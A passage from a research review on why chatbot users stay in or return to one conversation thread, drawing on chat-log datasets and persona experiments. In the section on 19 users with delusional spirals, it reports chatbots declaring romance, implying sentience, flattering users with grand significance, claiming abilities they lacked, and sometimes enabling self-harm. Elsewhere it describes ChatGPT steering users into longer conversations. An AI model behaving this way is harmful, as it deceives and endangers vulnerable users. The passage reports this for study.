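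Eight and five are too few to conclude much from, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that some users may have been testing the chatbot. The method could also miss the most relevant users, those who stay in one thread because they think they have to, since they may never write anything that shows it.

Another mistake is to believe that chatting trains the model. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), ten participants thought that what they typed could become training data and influence future answers. One thought so because ChatGPT's answers improved a lot within a thread. The improvement was probably real, since each request included her earlier messages, but this required no training. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) similarly thought that cross-chat memory worked by training the model further on their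 past chats.

Believing that they are training the chatbot may keep people in one thread if they think the training applies only to that thread. A user on OpenAI's forum spent days sharing books and knowledge to personalise one conversation, and was dismayed when it reached the limit. But another participant in the 2023 interviews avoided sharing her ChatGPT account because she feared other people's messages would spoil its training. She thought she was training the whole account, so any thread in it should have worked equally well.

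Willison suggests that the mistake is easy to make because chatbots imitate human conversation, and humans constantly learn from what others tell them. If he is right, the explanation based on ignorance partly overlaps with the one based on human-like design. A chatbot that talks like a person may lead users to think that it learns like one, and they may then stay in one conversation to keep what they think they have taught it, even if they feel no affection for it.

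### A rule for staying or leaving

A simple rule can combine most of these reasons. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it. A user continues an old thread when

*R* + *L* > *H*

where *R* is the re-explaining that the user saves by staying, *L* is the felt cost of leaving, and *H* is the expected harm from stale context, meaning old messages that are now wrong or distracting. All three are in minutes. *L* is the amount of extra work the user would accept in order not to leave.

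A programmer has failed with one approach and wants to try another. Moving the relevant code to a new thread takes five minutes, and the programmer has no attachment to the old one. If the programmer stays, there is a one-in-four chance that the model will mix in parts of the failed approach, which would take 40 minutes to sort out. The expected loss, *H*, is therefore 10 minutes, which is more than the five needed to move, so the programmer should start a new thread. Willison likewise recommends a fresh conversation when a model starts making obvious mistakes.

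**A diet plan.** A man has recorded three months of meals and weights in one thread. Explaining them again in a new one would take ten minutes. He has no feelings about this thread either, but there is a one-in-five chance that the model will use an outdated weight and he will lose half an hour, so *H* is 6. That is less than ten, so he continues. The risk is realistic. In *Seen this ChatGPT warning before?*, Sam describes keeping months of dates and numbers in one ChatGPT thread and then noticing that some came back wrong, though the post also promotes a fix.

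**A confidant.** A woman has discussed her divorce in one thread for months. She would also need 10 minutes to explain everything again, but she would accept another 15 minutes of work to avoid starting with a "stranger". Stale context can hurt here too, such as when the chatbot brings up a quarrel she has got over. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), six participants wanted their chatbot to keep a full record for continuity, while others wanted to remove conversations, and one wanted to block some memories temporarily. The woman's two reasons for staying add up to 25 minutes, so if *H* is again 6, she stays by a wide margin.

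The rule describes users' expectations, which may be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that old messages are sent along with each new one will set *H* to zero, so even a small saving is enough to keep them in the thread. Someone who believes they have trained the thread will greatly overestimate *R*.

### What should happen when re-explaining becomes cheap

Suppose the app now adds cross-chat memory, which removes a fraction *m* of the re-explaining. The user stays if (1 − *m*)*R* + *L* > *H*. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment gives a very rough idea of how large *m* might be. Directors used about 22 extra words per figure when they changed to a newcomer, about 11 when they changed to the partner who had watched on the monitor, and about 7 when they changed to the silent listener. Knowing the earlier conversation therefore cut the extra words by about 50 to 70 per cent. With *m* at one half,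 the results for the three cases are as follows.

| | *R* | *L* | *H* | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 < 10, new thread | 2.5 < 10, new thread |
| Diet plan | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 > 6, stays | 5 < 6, new thread |
| Confidant | 10 | 15 | 6 | 25 > 6, stays | 20 > 6, stays |

Only the man with the diet plan changes his behaviour, leaving once memory removes more than 40 per cent of the re-explaining. The woman would stay even if memory removed all of the re-explaining, because her 15 minutes of reluctance alone outweigh the harm.

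This assumes that the memory feature leaves outdated information behind. If it also carries the man's outdated weight into a new thread, he has less reason to start one. A memory feature that carries facts over well but is bad at discarding old ones might not reduce thread reuse much.

With that caveat, the explanations make different predictions about what cross-chat memory does to thread reuse:

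| Why the user stays | Expected change in thread reuse |
|---|---|
| To avoid re-explaining | Falls, especially where there was much to explain |
| To keep files and instructions at hand | Falls only if these carry over too |
| Habit | Little change |
| Belief that this thread has been trained | Little change until the user learns otherwise |
| The app has only one thread | None, since the user has no choice |
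| The partner seems to live in this thread | Little change |
| The partner seems to be the same in every thread | Falls, since any thread will now do |

If people reused threads less after a memory feature launched, that would be good evidence that they had been doing it to save effort. If reuse stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because habit and attachment both predict it. Researchers could separate the two by changing which page the app opens on. A habitual user will probably type into whatever appears, while an attached one will find the old thread.

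The last row of the table also means that human-like design could shorten threads. If a warm chatbot with good memory across chats convinces people that they will meet the same friend in any chat, they don't need to return to the old thread.

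## What chat records show about thread length and reuse

Researchers have collected millions of real chatbot conversations, and most of the threads are short. People who use ChatGPT a lot tend to have hundreds of threads. If people see a chatbot as a partner who lives in one thread, we would instead expect them to have one thread that grows for months and few others. Among one small group of troubled users, romance and claims of machine consciousness are more common in long threads, but the records don't show whether these topics make threads longer or long threads lead to these topics.

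### Most threads end after a few turns

The largest public collection is WildChat, the conversations with a free chatbot that O'Brien and colleagues searched for misconceptions. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 4.7 million conversations in a recent release, with an average of 1.7 turns. Nearly 95 per cent of the users had only one conversation, so their largest-thread share is automatically 100 per cent and is little evidence of a habit of returning to one thread.

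WildChat is a poor sample of ordinary use, however. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that highly practised users are overrepresented in it and that many prompts follow identical templates, for jobs such as translation, and look more like a program's requests than a person's. For comparison, they drew a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The sample has 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, or about 2.3 turns each, so short threads were normal in a mainstream product too.

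Another collection, ShareChat, consists of conversations that people chose to make public. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed its English conversations with four chatbots, together with American ones from WildChat. People may be more inclined to share a long exchange than a quick question, so ShareChat probably overstates how long conversations usually are.

In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 paid participants each used a chatbot for two everyday tasks of their own choosing. They had ten minutes per task and noted their thoughts as they worked.

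These researchers measure conversation length differently. If a user asks two questions and gets two answers, Karnam and colleagues count two turns. Jin and colleagues count every message as a turn, so they would count four. Biswas and Lin pair each answer with the user's next message, so they would count one. They also leave out conversations in which the user wrote only once. The table counts turns as Karnam and colleagues do.

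| Collection | Mean turns per thread | Median turns per thread |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, all threads | 1.7 | 1 (earlier release) |
| WildChat, American threads with at least two user messages | 4.3 | 3 |
| Bing Copilot, random sample | 2.3 | not given |
| ShareChat: ChatGPT, at least two user messages | 8.5 | 4 |
| ShareChat: Gemini, at least two user messages | 12.2 | 4 |
| ShareChat: Grok, at least two user messages | 7.2 | 4 |
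| ShareChat: Perplexity, at least two user messages | 2.6 | 2 |
| ThoughtTrace | 4.0 | 4 |

The medians are more informative than the means, because a few huge threads can raise a mean. The public Gemini conversations average 12.2 turns, but at least half of them have four or fewer. The median also depends on which threads are included. In the two WildChat rows, leaving out single questions and conversations from other countries raises it from one turn to three.

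### Complete histories from ChatGPT users

These collections are poorly suited to studying thread reuse. WildChat's chatbot had no user accounts, the ThoughtTrace participants had only ten minutes, and ShareChat contains individual conversations, not people's histories. Karnam and colleagues therefore built InVivoGPT. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and asked them to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026. Most of the conversations took place before the participants knew a researcher would see them.

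InVivoGPT contains 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns. The average participant had about 461 threads, with 6.0 turns in each. That is more than three times the average length in WildChat, but the average participant was still far from keeping everything in one thread. A participant with the average total of about 2,750 turns would need one thread of 1,375 turns to reach a largest-thread share of 50 per cent.

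The average thread lasted 16.6 hours. Six turns take only minutes, so this must include gaps between visits, which means at least some people went back to old threads. Karnam and colleagues compared these threads with those of 300 WildChat users who were active enough to meet the same entry requirements. The WildChat threads averaged 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours. Part of the difference is probably due to the apps, since only ChatGPT kept a list of each user's old threads.

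Threads in InVivoGPT vary widely around both averages. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 17.8 turns for length and 198.7 hours for duration, and the duration figure is twelve times the mean. To take an invented example, if 993 of every 1,000 threads ended immediately and the other seven lasted 100 days each, the mean and standard deviation of the durations would be about the same as in InVivoGPT. A user with 461 threads would then have about three that lasted for months. Many other patterns fit the same two numbers, so this is not an estimate. But users could easily have a habit of returning to a few favourite threads even when the averages suggest brief, scattered use.

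The collection can't show how many people keep all their chats in a single thread, because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to enter. Ben, the invented user who opened a thread for every session, would have qualified after about five months, but Ana, who kept everything in one thread, never would have. Someone with 99 quick questions and one thread of 3,000 turns could take part, but the published averages don't show how many such people did. The researchers could calculate each participant's thread reuse and largest-thread share from the conversation identifiers and message times in the donated files.

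Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, studied a smaller collection with no such minimum, the full histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. The students had 1,631 chats, an average of about 45 each, though the number varied widely. The chats averaged about 6.5 messages and 13.2 minutes. The students seem to have opened a chat for a piece of coursework and finished with it in one sitting. They also seem to have returned to old threads much less than the InVivoGPT participants did, although the two teams may have measured duration differently. Thirty-six students at one university are too few to show how rare single-thread users are.

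### Unrelated questions in the same thread

Some people use one thread for several purposes. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini, who sent more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025. The researchers wanted to analyse conversations about health and money, but found that a stored conversation could contain several unrelated topics, so they divided the longer ones into "subchats".

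Their procedure kept any conversation of ten or fewer prompts whole. In longer conversations, it compared each prompt with the one before and kept the two together if they shared an uncommon word. Otherwise, the prompt began a new subchat unless it was very short, because prompts such as "why?" contain too little information to signal a change of topic. The procedure produced about 395,000 subchats, averaging 2.8 prompts each.

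The procedure can also split a conversation that the user regards as one. A woman planning her sister's birthday might ask about marzipan and then about train times, and the two questions would share no uncommon words. So the number of subchats doesn't measure how often users really changed topic, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many threads mixed topics.

Not having to explain things again can't be why people mix unrelated topics in one thread. Someone who asks about a mortgage in a thread about knee pain gains nothing from the old messages and may even get a worse answer. People may do this out of habit or because they want to tell everything to the same conversation partner.

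The ThoughtTrace records support the more mundane explanation. A tutorial showed participants the "New Chat" button before they began, and they could use it at any time. The 1,058 participants did two tasks each, or 2,116 in total, and the collection has 2,155 conversations, so hardly anyone opened a second thread during a task. Yet Jin and colleagues classified 12.5 per cent of user messages as completely new requests, a category that excludes the first request in each conversation. People therefore typed roughly a thousand new requests into threads they already had open.

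These participants had known the chatbot for only a few minutes and weren't told which model it was, so probably few of them stayed out of attachment. More likely, the text box was in front of them and they saw no reason to press another button. This evidence only covers staying in a thread during one sitting, and returning to it a week later is a different decision. Still, a mixed thread by itself is weak evidence of a relationship.

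### ChatGPT sounded more human, but users wrote much as before

Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the messages in InVivoGPT, and it marked 47.1 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as having human-like wording. Of these, two thirds used "I" or similar words, 36.6 per cent (about 17 per cent of all ChatGPT messages) expressed an internal state, as in "I am glad", and 9.3 per cent (about 4 per cent of all ChatGPT messages) contained relationship-building language, such as sympathy for the user's troubles.

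The model flagged signs of anthropomorphism in 22.5 per cent of users' messages. Of those, 71.7 per cent contained "you" or "your", and 17.5 per cent contained "please" or another polite expression, so "Can you make this shorter?" would count. Gibbons's interviews showed that people are polite to chatbots for various reasons, so the 22.5 per cent figure measures conversational wording. The share of users who believed they were talking to somebody could be much lower.

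The share of ChatGPT messages with human-like wording rose from about 30 per cent in mid-2024, when OpenAI had just introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, to around 60 per cent. The share of users' messages with such wording stayed between 20 and 30 per cent throughout. If human-like cues lead people to see the chatbot as a partner, one might expect users' wording to change more than it did. The cues may have had little effect, or people who did come to see the chatbot as a partner may have kept writing "you" and "please" as they had before. This measure is too crude to distinguish between the two explanations.

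Ammari and colleagues used the students' histories to predict how many messages a student would send in a week from what had happened the week before. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor, ahead of every kind of task, which is a hint that this human-like cue matters. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a mistake and corrects it. Students tended to send fewer messages after weeks in which they had to rephrase their prompts or ChatGPT said it couldn't do something.

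ChatGPT usually apologises because a user has objected to an answer, which happens more often when the user is working hard on something. If an assignment lasts a fortnight, a busy week with many apologies will be followed by another busy week. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy assignment period could produce a link between apologies and later use. They also predicted the total number of messages, which doesn't show whether returning students continued an old thread or opened a new one each time.

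### Companion conversations caught up with the others

Karnam and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the role ChatGPT played in each turn. It was an adviser in 47.6 per cent of turns, an assistant in 38.1 per cent and a companion in 14.2 per cent. They defined a companion as talking socially or sympathetically, on a fairly equal footing with the user. Companion turns made up 35.2 per cent of spoken conversation but 13.7 per cent of the rest. This fits both the idea that a voice makes a chatbot seem more like a person and the idea that people switch to voice when they want to chat.

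More participants came to use ChatGPT for companionship. Before GPT-4o, around 40 per cent had at least one companion turn in a given month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70 per cent did. Companion turns rose from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent of the average participant's turns. That is still below their 14.2 per cent share of all participants' turns combined, so a minority of participants must account for a large part of the companion turns.

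The companion conversations in this collection also became longer. They started out shorter and more fragmented than conversations with an adviser or assistant, but by mid-2025 they had about as many turns. This partly supports the claim that seeing the chatbot as a partner makes people keep a conversation going. But a strong effect would probably have made companion conversations longer than those about tax or job applications.

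There are three reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the comparison in either direction. GPT-4o's role labels were correct for 72 per cent of the 50 conversations that researchers checked by hand. Role-play was the topic of 43.3 per cent of companion interactions, so a long one may be a story whose plot interests the user. The analysis also excluded 246 conversations, either because they exceeded GPT-4o's input limit or because the results were badly formatted. These were fewer than one in 500, but anyone studying people who keep to one thread would want to start with the conversations that were too long to process.

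Participants who started using ChatGPT later could account for part of the increase in companion conversations in InVivoGPT. In Bing Copilot, the number of user messages per conversation grew by about half in six months, although individual users barely changed their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most of this growth came from new users who behaved differently from the earlier ones.

### More suggestions, and more users who follow them

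ChatGPT also became more active in keeping conversations going. Karnam and colleagues call it "steering" when ChatGPT ends a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information and the user takes it up. Users took up such a question or request in 18.3 per cent of turns and ignored one in 24.6 per cent, while ChatGPT made neither in the remaining 57.1 per cent. About 11 per cent of conversations included steering at least once before GPT-4o, and almost 50 per cent did afterwards. The share was 42.3 per cent for companion conversations and 25.3 per cent for those with an adviser.

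Conversations with successful steering were also longer, and Karnam and colleagues suggest that steering leads to deeper and more extended interactions. That may well be true, but the correlation would appear even if steering had no effect on length, because longer conversations give users more chances to follow a suggestion. If the chance were always 18.3 per cent per opportunity, the probability that a conversation contained at least one followed suggestion would rise to 64 per cent with five opportunities and 87 per cent with ten. Measuring the effect of steering would require an experiment in which researchers switched the suggestions off for some users.

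### Nineteen users who described psychological harm

The most detailed evidence on human-like conversation and thread length comes from people whose chatbot use went badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. The researchers recruited some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One died by suicide. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81 per cent came from chats with GPT-4o.

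The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for what a user or chatbot may do in a message. The codes include a chatbot declaring romantic interest, a chatbot implying that it is sentient, and a user treating the chatbot as a person with rights. The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on how well each relevant code applied, with the three previous messages as context. A message received a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

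On average across the participants, 65 per cent of chatbot messages contained praise or reassurance, 37.5 per cent gave the user or their ideas grand significance, and 21.2 per cent claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. Chatbots declared romantic interest in 9.1 per cent of messages, and users did so in 5.8 per cent. Fifteen of the 19 users declared romantic interest at least five times.

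The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages in the logs. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

### How the regression works

To find out which messages go with long conversations, Moore and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each code. A regression estimates how one quantity varies with others. Here it took this form:

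log(messages remaining) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*F* + error

*A* is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't. *F* is the fraction of the conversation that has taken place, so it is 0.5 halfway through. The researchers included *F* because a message near the start has more messages after it than one near the end. The number of interest, *β*₁, compares messages with and without the code at the same relative position.

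Because the equation uses logarithms, raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of *β*₁ gives a multiplier for the number of messages remaining. If *β*₁ is 0.69, the multiplier is about 2. If messages without the code typically have 10 messages after them, messages with it would typically have 20, and 500 would likewise become 1,000. A coefficient of 0 means no difference, and a negative coefficient means that fewer messages remain.

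| *β*₁ | Multiplier | If 40 messages would otherwise remain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.41 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 80 |

The multiplier was more than 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it, and more than 1.5 for chatbot messages that claimed sentience. Claims to abilities the chatbot didn't have and statements that gave the user grand significance were also among the codes with the largest positive coefficients.

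### Does romance make a thread longer?

The regression shows, in effect, that romantic messages occur in conversations that are about twice as long overall. It doesn't show that people talk for twice as long after a declaration of love. Once a message's relative position is fixed, the number of remaining messages depends only on the length of the whole conversation. Halfway through a conversation of 200 messages, 100 remain, and halfway through one of 100, 50 remain.

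If a user first declares love at message 900 of a 1,000-message thread, 100 messages follow, compared with 10 after an ordinary message at the same relative position in a 100-message thread. The declaration therefore counts as strong evidence that romance goes with long conversations, although it can't have caused the 899 messages before it. Long threads give romance time to develop, so thread length could explain the entire association. Moore and colleagues allow for both directions in their summary, writing that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

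Users also drew human-like replies from the chatbots. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. This fits Maeda's finding that friendly prompts draw friendlier answers. A user's wish for intimacy could therefore explain both the declarations and the length of the conversation.

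Differences between the participants could produce the same result. One person's conversations had a median of 196 messages and another's had a median of six. The equation has no term for who was writing, so if the people who had long conversations also tended to have romantic ones, romance would appear to lengthen conversations even if it made no difference to any individual. Moore and colleagues did allow for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated their margins of error, which rightly makes the estimates less certain but doesn't remove the differences between people. It would be better to compare romantic and unromantic threads from the same user.

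All 19 participants came to the study because of harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. They also had no comparison group of contented users. Romance may go with long threads among people like these participants but not among people who use a thread to plan meals. It is equally possible that many contented companion users show the same pattern and never contact a support group.

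### Some codes were much more reliable than others

Moore and colleagues checked the labels by having people code 560 messages, 20 for each code. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the majority of the human judges, and 0.61 among the humans themselves, so the model did almost as well as could be expected.

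This average conceals large differences. The last column shows how often the humans confirmed a code that the model had assigned:

| Code | Kappa, model and humans | Model's positives that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 9 of 12 |
| User expresses friendship | 0.36 | 5 of 12 |
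| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 0.25 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.03 | 1 of 6 |

The main results on romance and sentience rest on the better codes. Twenty messages per code is a small sample, but eleven out of twelve is reassuring. The friendship code is weaker, and friendship is probably what most people have in mind when they call a chatbot a partner. The human judges hardly agreed with each other about it either (0.11 for chatbot messages). One message the model counted as friendship was "Roger that, Commander Data", along with an acknowledgement. So the study provides little evidence on whether ordinary friendliness goes with long threads.

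### Strong attachment and hundreds of threads

Even these 19 users generally had more than one conversation. Their logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a mean of 82 messages and a median of 14, or seven turns. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, in a document or PDF file. They may have had others they didn't supply, so the share of their messages in their largest thread is unknown.

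For the remaining 14, one can estimate the share by counting all messages, including the chatbot's. It ranges from 1.2 to 18.6 per cent, with a median of about 6.5. Some examples:

| Participant | Conversations | Messages | Longest conversation | Largest-thread share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most messages | 984 | 121,415 | 1,418 | 1.2% |
| Longest single conversation | 323 | 67,759 | 5,067 | 7.5% |
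| Longest typical conversation (median 196) | 83 | 32,353 | 1,161 | 3.6% |
| Highest share | 120 | 5,677 | 1,054 | 18.6% |

These people had some extremely long threads. One ran to 5,067 messages, or about 2,500 turns, almost as many as the average InVivoGPT participant had in total. The same person exchanged more than 62,000 messages in other threads. Length limits may have forced some of the moves to new threads, and people whose largest thread holds a small share of their messages may still return to old threads. But a user can have an intense relationship with a chatbot and spread it over hundreds of conversations.

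Moore and colleagues describe users who composed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into a new conversation and to check that it was still the same one. One user tried to make the chatbot independent of any single thread by asking for a text that would preserve its personality, which the user pasted into several conversations and kept improving. Another, who mentioned only work, wanted to return to the same thread and asked, "can i leave this thread and come back later", and whether all the work would still be there.

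## Experiments that vary how human-like the chatbot is

In Moore and colleagues' chat logs, romantic messages are associated with threads about twice as long, but the romance could be a result of the length. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign people to a more or less human-like chatbot. The groups start out alike, so a later difference between them comes from the design or from chance. In the largest such experiment, people wrote about a quarter more to a warmer chatbot. But the app gave each person only one thread, so nobody could start another instead of continuing it.

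### A warm and a businesslike persona at Agnes AI

Agnes AI is a chatbot app from Singapore that answers questions and makes images, videos, slide decks and reports. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran with the company on 9,586 new users. From 12 to 30 December 2025, 4,865 of them talked to a "relational" persona and 4,721 to a "non-relational" one. Both personas used the same small model, with about eight billion parameters, and could do the same things, so they differed only in their system prompts.

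The relational prompt instructed the model to "build connection", acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, write "we", and ask how the user felt the conversation was going. The non-relational prompt instructed it to give the answer first, in short sentences and bulleted lists, and included the line "Do not use 50 words when 10 will do."

| Over 18 days | Average user | Effect of the relational persona |
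|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1.7 | +8.1% |
| Total time in sessions | 17.6 minutes | +10.6% |
| Turns | 10.8 | +24.2% |
| Files created | 2.7 | +12.3% |
| Intent entropy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | +5.8% |

Turns rose 24.2 per cent and sessions rose 8.1 per cent, so each session had about 15 per cent more turns on average (1.242 / 1.081). Most of the extra conversation therefore came from longer visits rather than more frequent ones.

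The 24.2 per cent increase is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues estimated it with a Poisson regression, a method for counts which assumes that the variance equals the mean. Here the variance is about 160 times the mean (the mean is 10.8 turns and the standard deviation 41.4) because a few people wrote a great deal, so the method gives a margin of error that is far too narrow. As a check, the researchers also ran an ordinary linear regression, which doesn't make this assumption, and found an increase of 2.3 turns per user, with a 95 per cent margin from about 0.7 to 4.0. The persona very probably made people write more, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. The percentages for other counts in this experiment need similar caution.

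### What counted as a session, and as a change of purpose

Li and colleagues started a new session whenever at least 30 minutes passed between two turns. In their example, a user asks for a product picture for a coffee brand, returns 40 minutes later for advice on a personal problem, and 47 minutes after that asks a factual question about the Philippines. These requests count as three sessions in one thread, but with a 60-minute limit they would count as one. The choice of limit hardly affects the result, since the relational persona raised the number of sessions by 7.3 per cent with a 60-minute limit and 7.1 per cent with a 90-minute one. Still, some of the returns came after a break about as long as lunch, which is a much weaker sign of attachment to a conversation than coming back after a week.

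The last row of the table measures how much people mixed their purposes. The researchers sorted turns into tasks, socialising and seeking knowledge, and left out meaningless ones such as a lone question mark. They then calculated

*E* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃) / ln 3

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of a user's turns with each purpose, and a share of zero adds nothing. *E* is 0 if all turns have the same purpose and 1 if the three purposes are equally common.

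Suppose a woman sends four requests about a picture of a cake. All four are tasks, so *E* is 0. The chatbot then asks whether she is happy with how things are going, and she types "Yes, thanks". Now four fifths of her turns are tasks and one fifth are socialising:

*E* = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) / ln 3 = 0.50 / 1.10 = 0.46

One polite reply has taken her from the minimum to well above the average of 0.27. This could easily have happened in the experiment, because the relational prompt told the model to ask this kind of question, and Li and colleagues classified short replies such as "Yes, please" as socialising unless they led the chatbot to produce a file. Each answer also adds a turn. Some of the increase in both measures may therefore come from people answering the chatbot's questions, whether or not they felt any closer to it.

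The businesslike persona could also have widened the gap, since a user who gets the answer in the first line may have nothing left to ask. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of warmth from that of wordiness or questions. Its data are account records, activity logs and transcripts, which can't show whether users of the relational persona thought of it as more of a person.

### The effect depended on why people came

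The first message a person sends can't be a reaction to the persona, because the chatbot hasn't replied yet. Li and colleagues could therefore compare the effect among people who arrived for different reasons:

| Purpose of the opening message | Users | Turns in first session | Files in first session | Later sessions with this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 3,960 | +0.7% (not significant) | +2.5% (not significant) | +12.2% |
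| Socialising | 3,248 | +16.0% | +2.8% (not significant) | +49.4% |
| Knowledge | 1,884 | +15.9% | +18.7% | +9.3% (not significant) |

The last column covers all 9,586 users and sorts each later session by its own opening message, so if a person first came for a picture and later came to chat, the later session counts under socialising.

The warmth in the first session didn't affect people who came to get something done. People who came to socialise and people who came to learn both wrote about 16 per cent more, but only the learners also got more files from the chatbot. Those who came to socialise also moved between purposes in more varied ways. The difference between more writing and more files matters to a company that pays for every reply, and Li and colleagues advise firms to count conversation and output separately.

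The 49.4 per cent figure best fits the idea of a partner to whom people return, but it comes from a small group. The chance that a user ever came back to socialise rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and the published estimates imply that about 6 per cent of users ever did so. The effect on all turns was also larger later, at 16 per cent in the first six days, 56 per cent in the next six and 48 per cent in the last six. Since the average user had only 1.7 sessions, the later figures depend on the few users who remained, and the last one is only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1).

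### Why this is not evidence of choosing a thread

Agnes AI's users, like the teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through WhatsApp, could not open a second thread. Every user's largest-thread share was therefore 100 per cent whichever persona they had, so thread reuse could not be compared between personas.

The experiment shows that a warmer persona makes a thread grow faster when users can't start a new one. The figures imply an average of about 9.6 turns with the businesslike persona and 11.9 with the warm one. If the app had offered a "new chat" button, those 2.3 extra turns might have gone into the old thread or into new ones, so these data couldn't distinguish the invented users Ana and Ben.

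These threads were also short, averaging about 5,200 characters, or roughly two printed pages, including the chatbot's replies. Eleven turns gave little opportunity for whatever keeps someone in a thousand-turn conversation to develop.

### Text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of human-likeness. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. One group typed to the ordinary version. A second group spoke to a voice version instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient", and a third spoke to one meant to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

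The researchers also varied the topic. A third of the participants could talk about anything, a third got a personal subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. This made nine groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis included the 981 who completed the study.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
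|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Chatbot messages classed as empathetic | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Emotional dependence in the last week, compared with text (scale of 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The most useful comparison is between the two voices, which differed only in their instructions. People spent about 11 per cent longer with the engaging one, a statistically significant difference. This happens to be close to the 10.6 per cent increase in time at Agnes AI. The comparison with text is less reliable because the researchers had to estimate typing time from the number of messages.

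However, people confided more in the text chatbot than in either voice and used more emotional language with it, so more time did not mean more emotional conversations. Participants made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral one for advice more often, but they shared problems and sought support about equally often with both. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design doesn't necessarily lead to more emotional engagement or worse outcomes.

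The conclusion is sound, but the table shows that the result isn't simply a failure of human-likeness. The text chatbot had no voice, but its wording was the most sympathetic of the three, so it was the least human-like in sound and the most human-like in empathy. The researchers suggest that people may have opened up more in text because typing is more private than speaking aloud and because they could imagine whatever voice they liked.

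The differences in dependence are also tiny. Participants' dependence scores averaged 1.45 on the five-point scale at the start, and the engaging voice was associated with a final score 0.11 lower than text. When the researchers analysed all the weekly measurements together, neither voice differed significantly from text in dependence, loneliness, social contact or problematic use.

Amount of use was a better predictor. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less contact with others. They were not assigned to spend more time, so whatever led them to do so may also explain their loneliness. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less social contact and more problematic use than text was. One would expect the opposite if warmth were the main danger.

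The trial provides little evidence about whether people wanted to come back. Participants received $100 for finishing and had to visit daily. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, so a person who stopped because they found the neutral voice dull would be missing from the results. The instructions also asked participants to start a conversation each day, and two thirds of them had a new subject every time, so even a count of their threads would mainly show how they had understood the instructions.

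### Three weeks with Replika or with word games

Both trials so far changed the chatbot's design, but the claim about long threads also requires that users perceive the chatbot as a person. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) measured this perception in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play the New York Times's word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The results are based on the 155 who finished. Three times during the study, participants answered 22 questions about whether Replika, or the games, could do things such as feel pain, plan actions or be conscious.

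On average, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but not after three.

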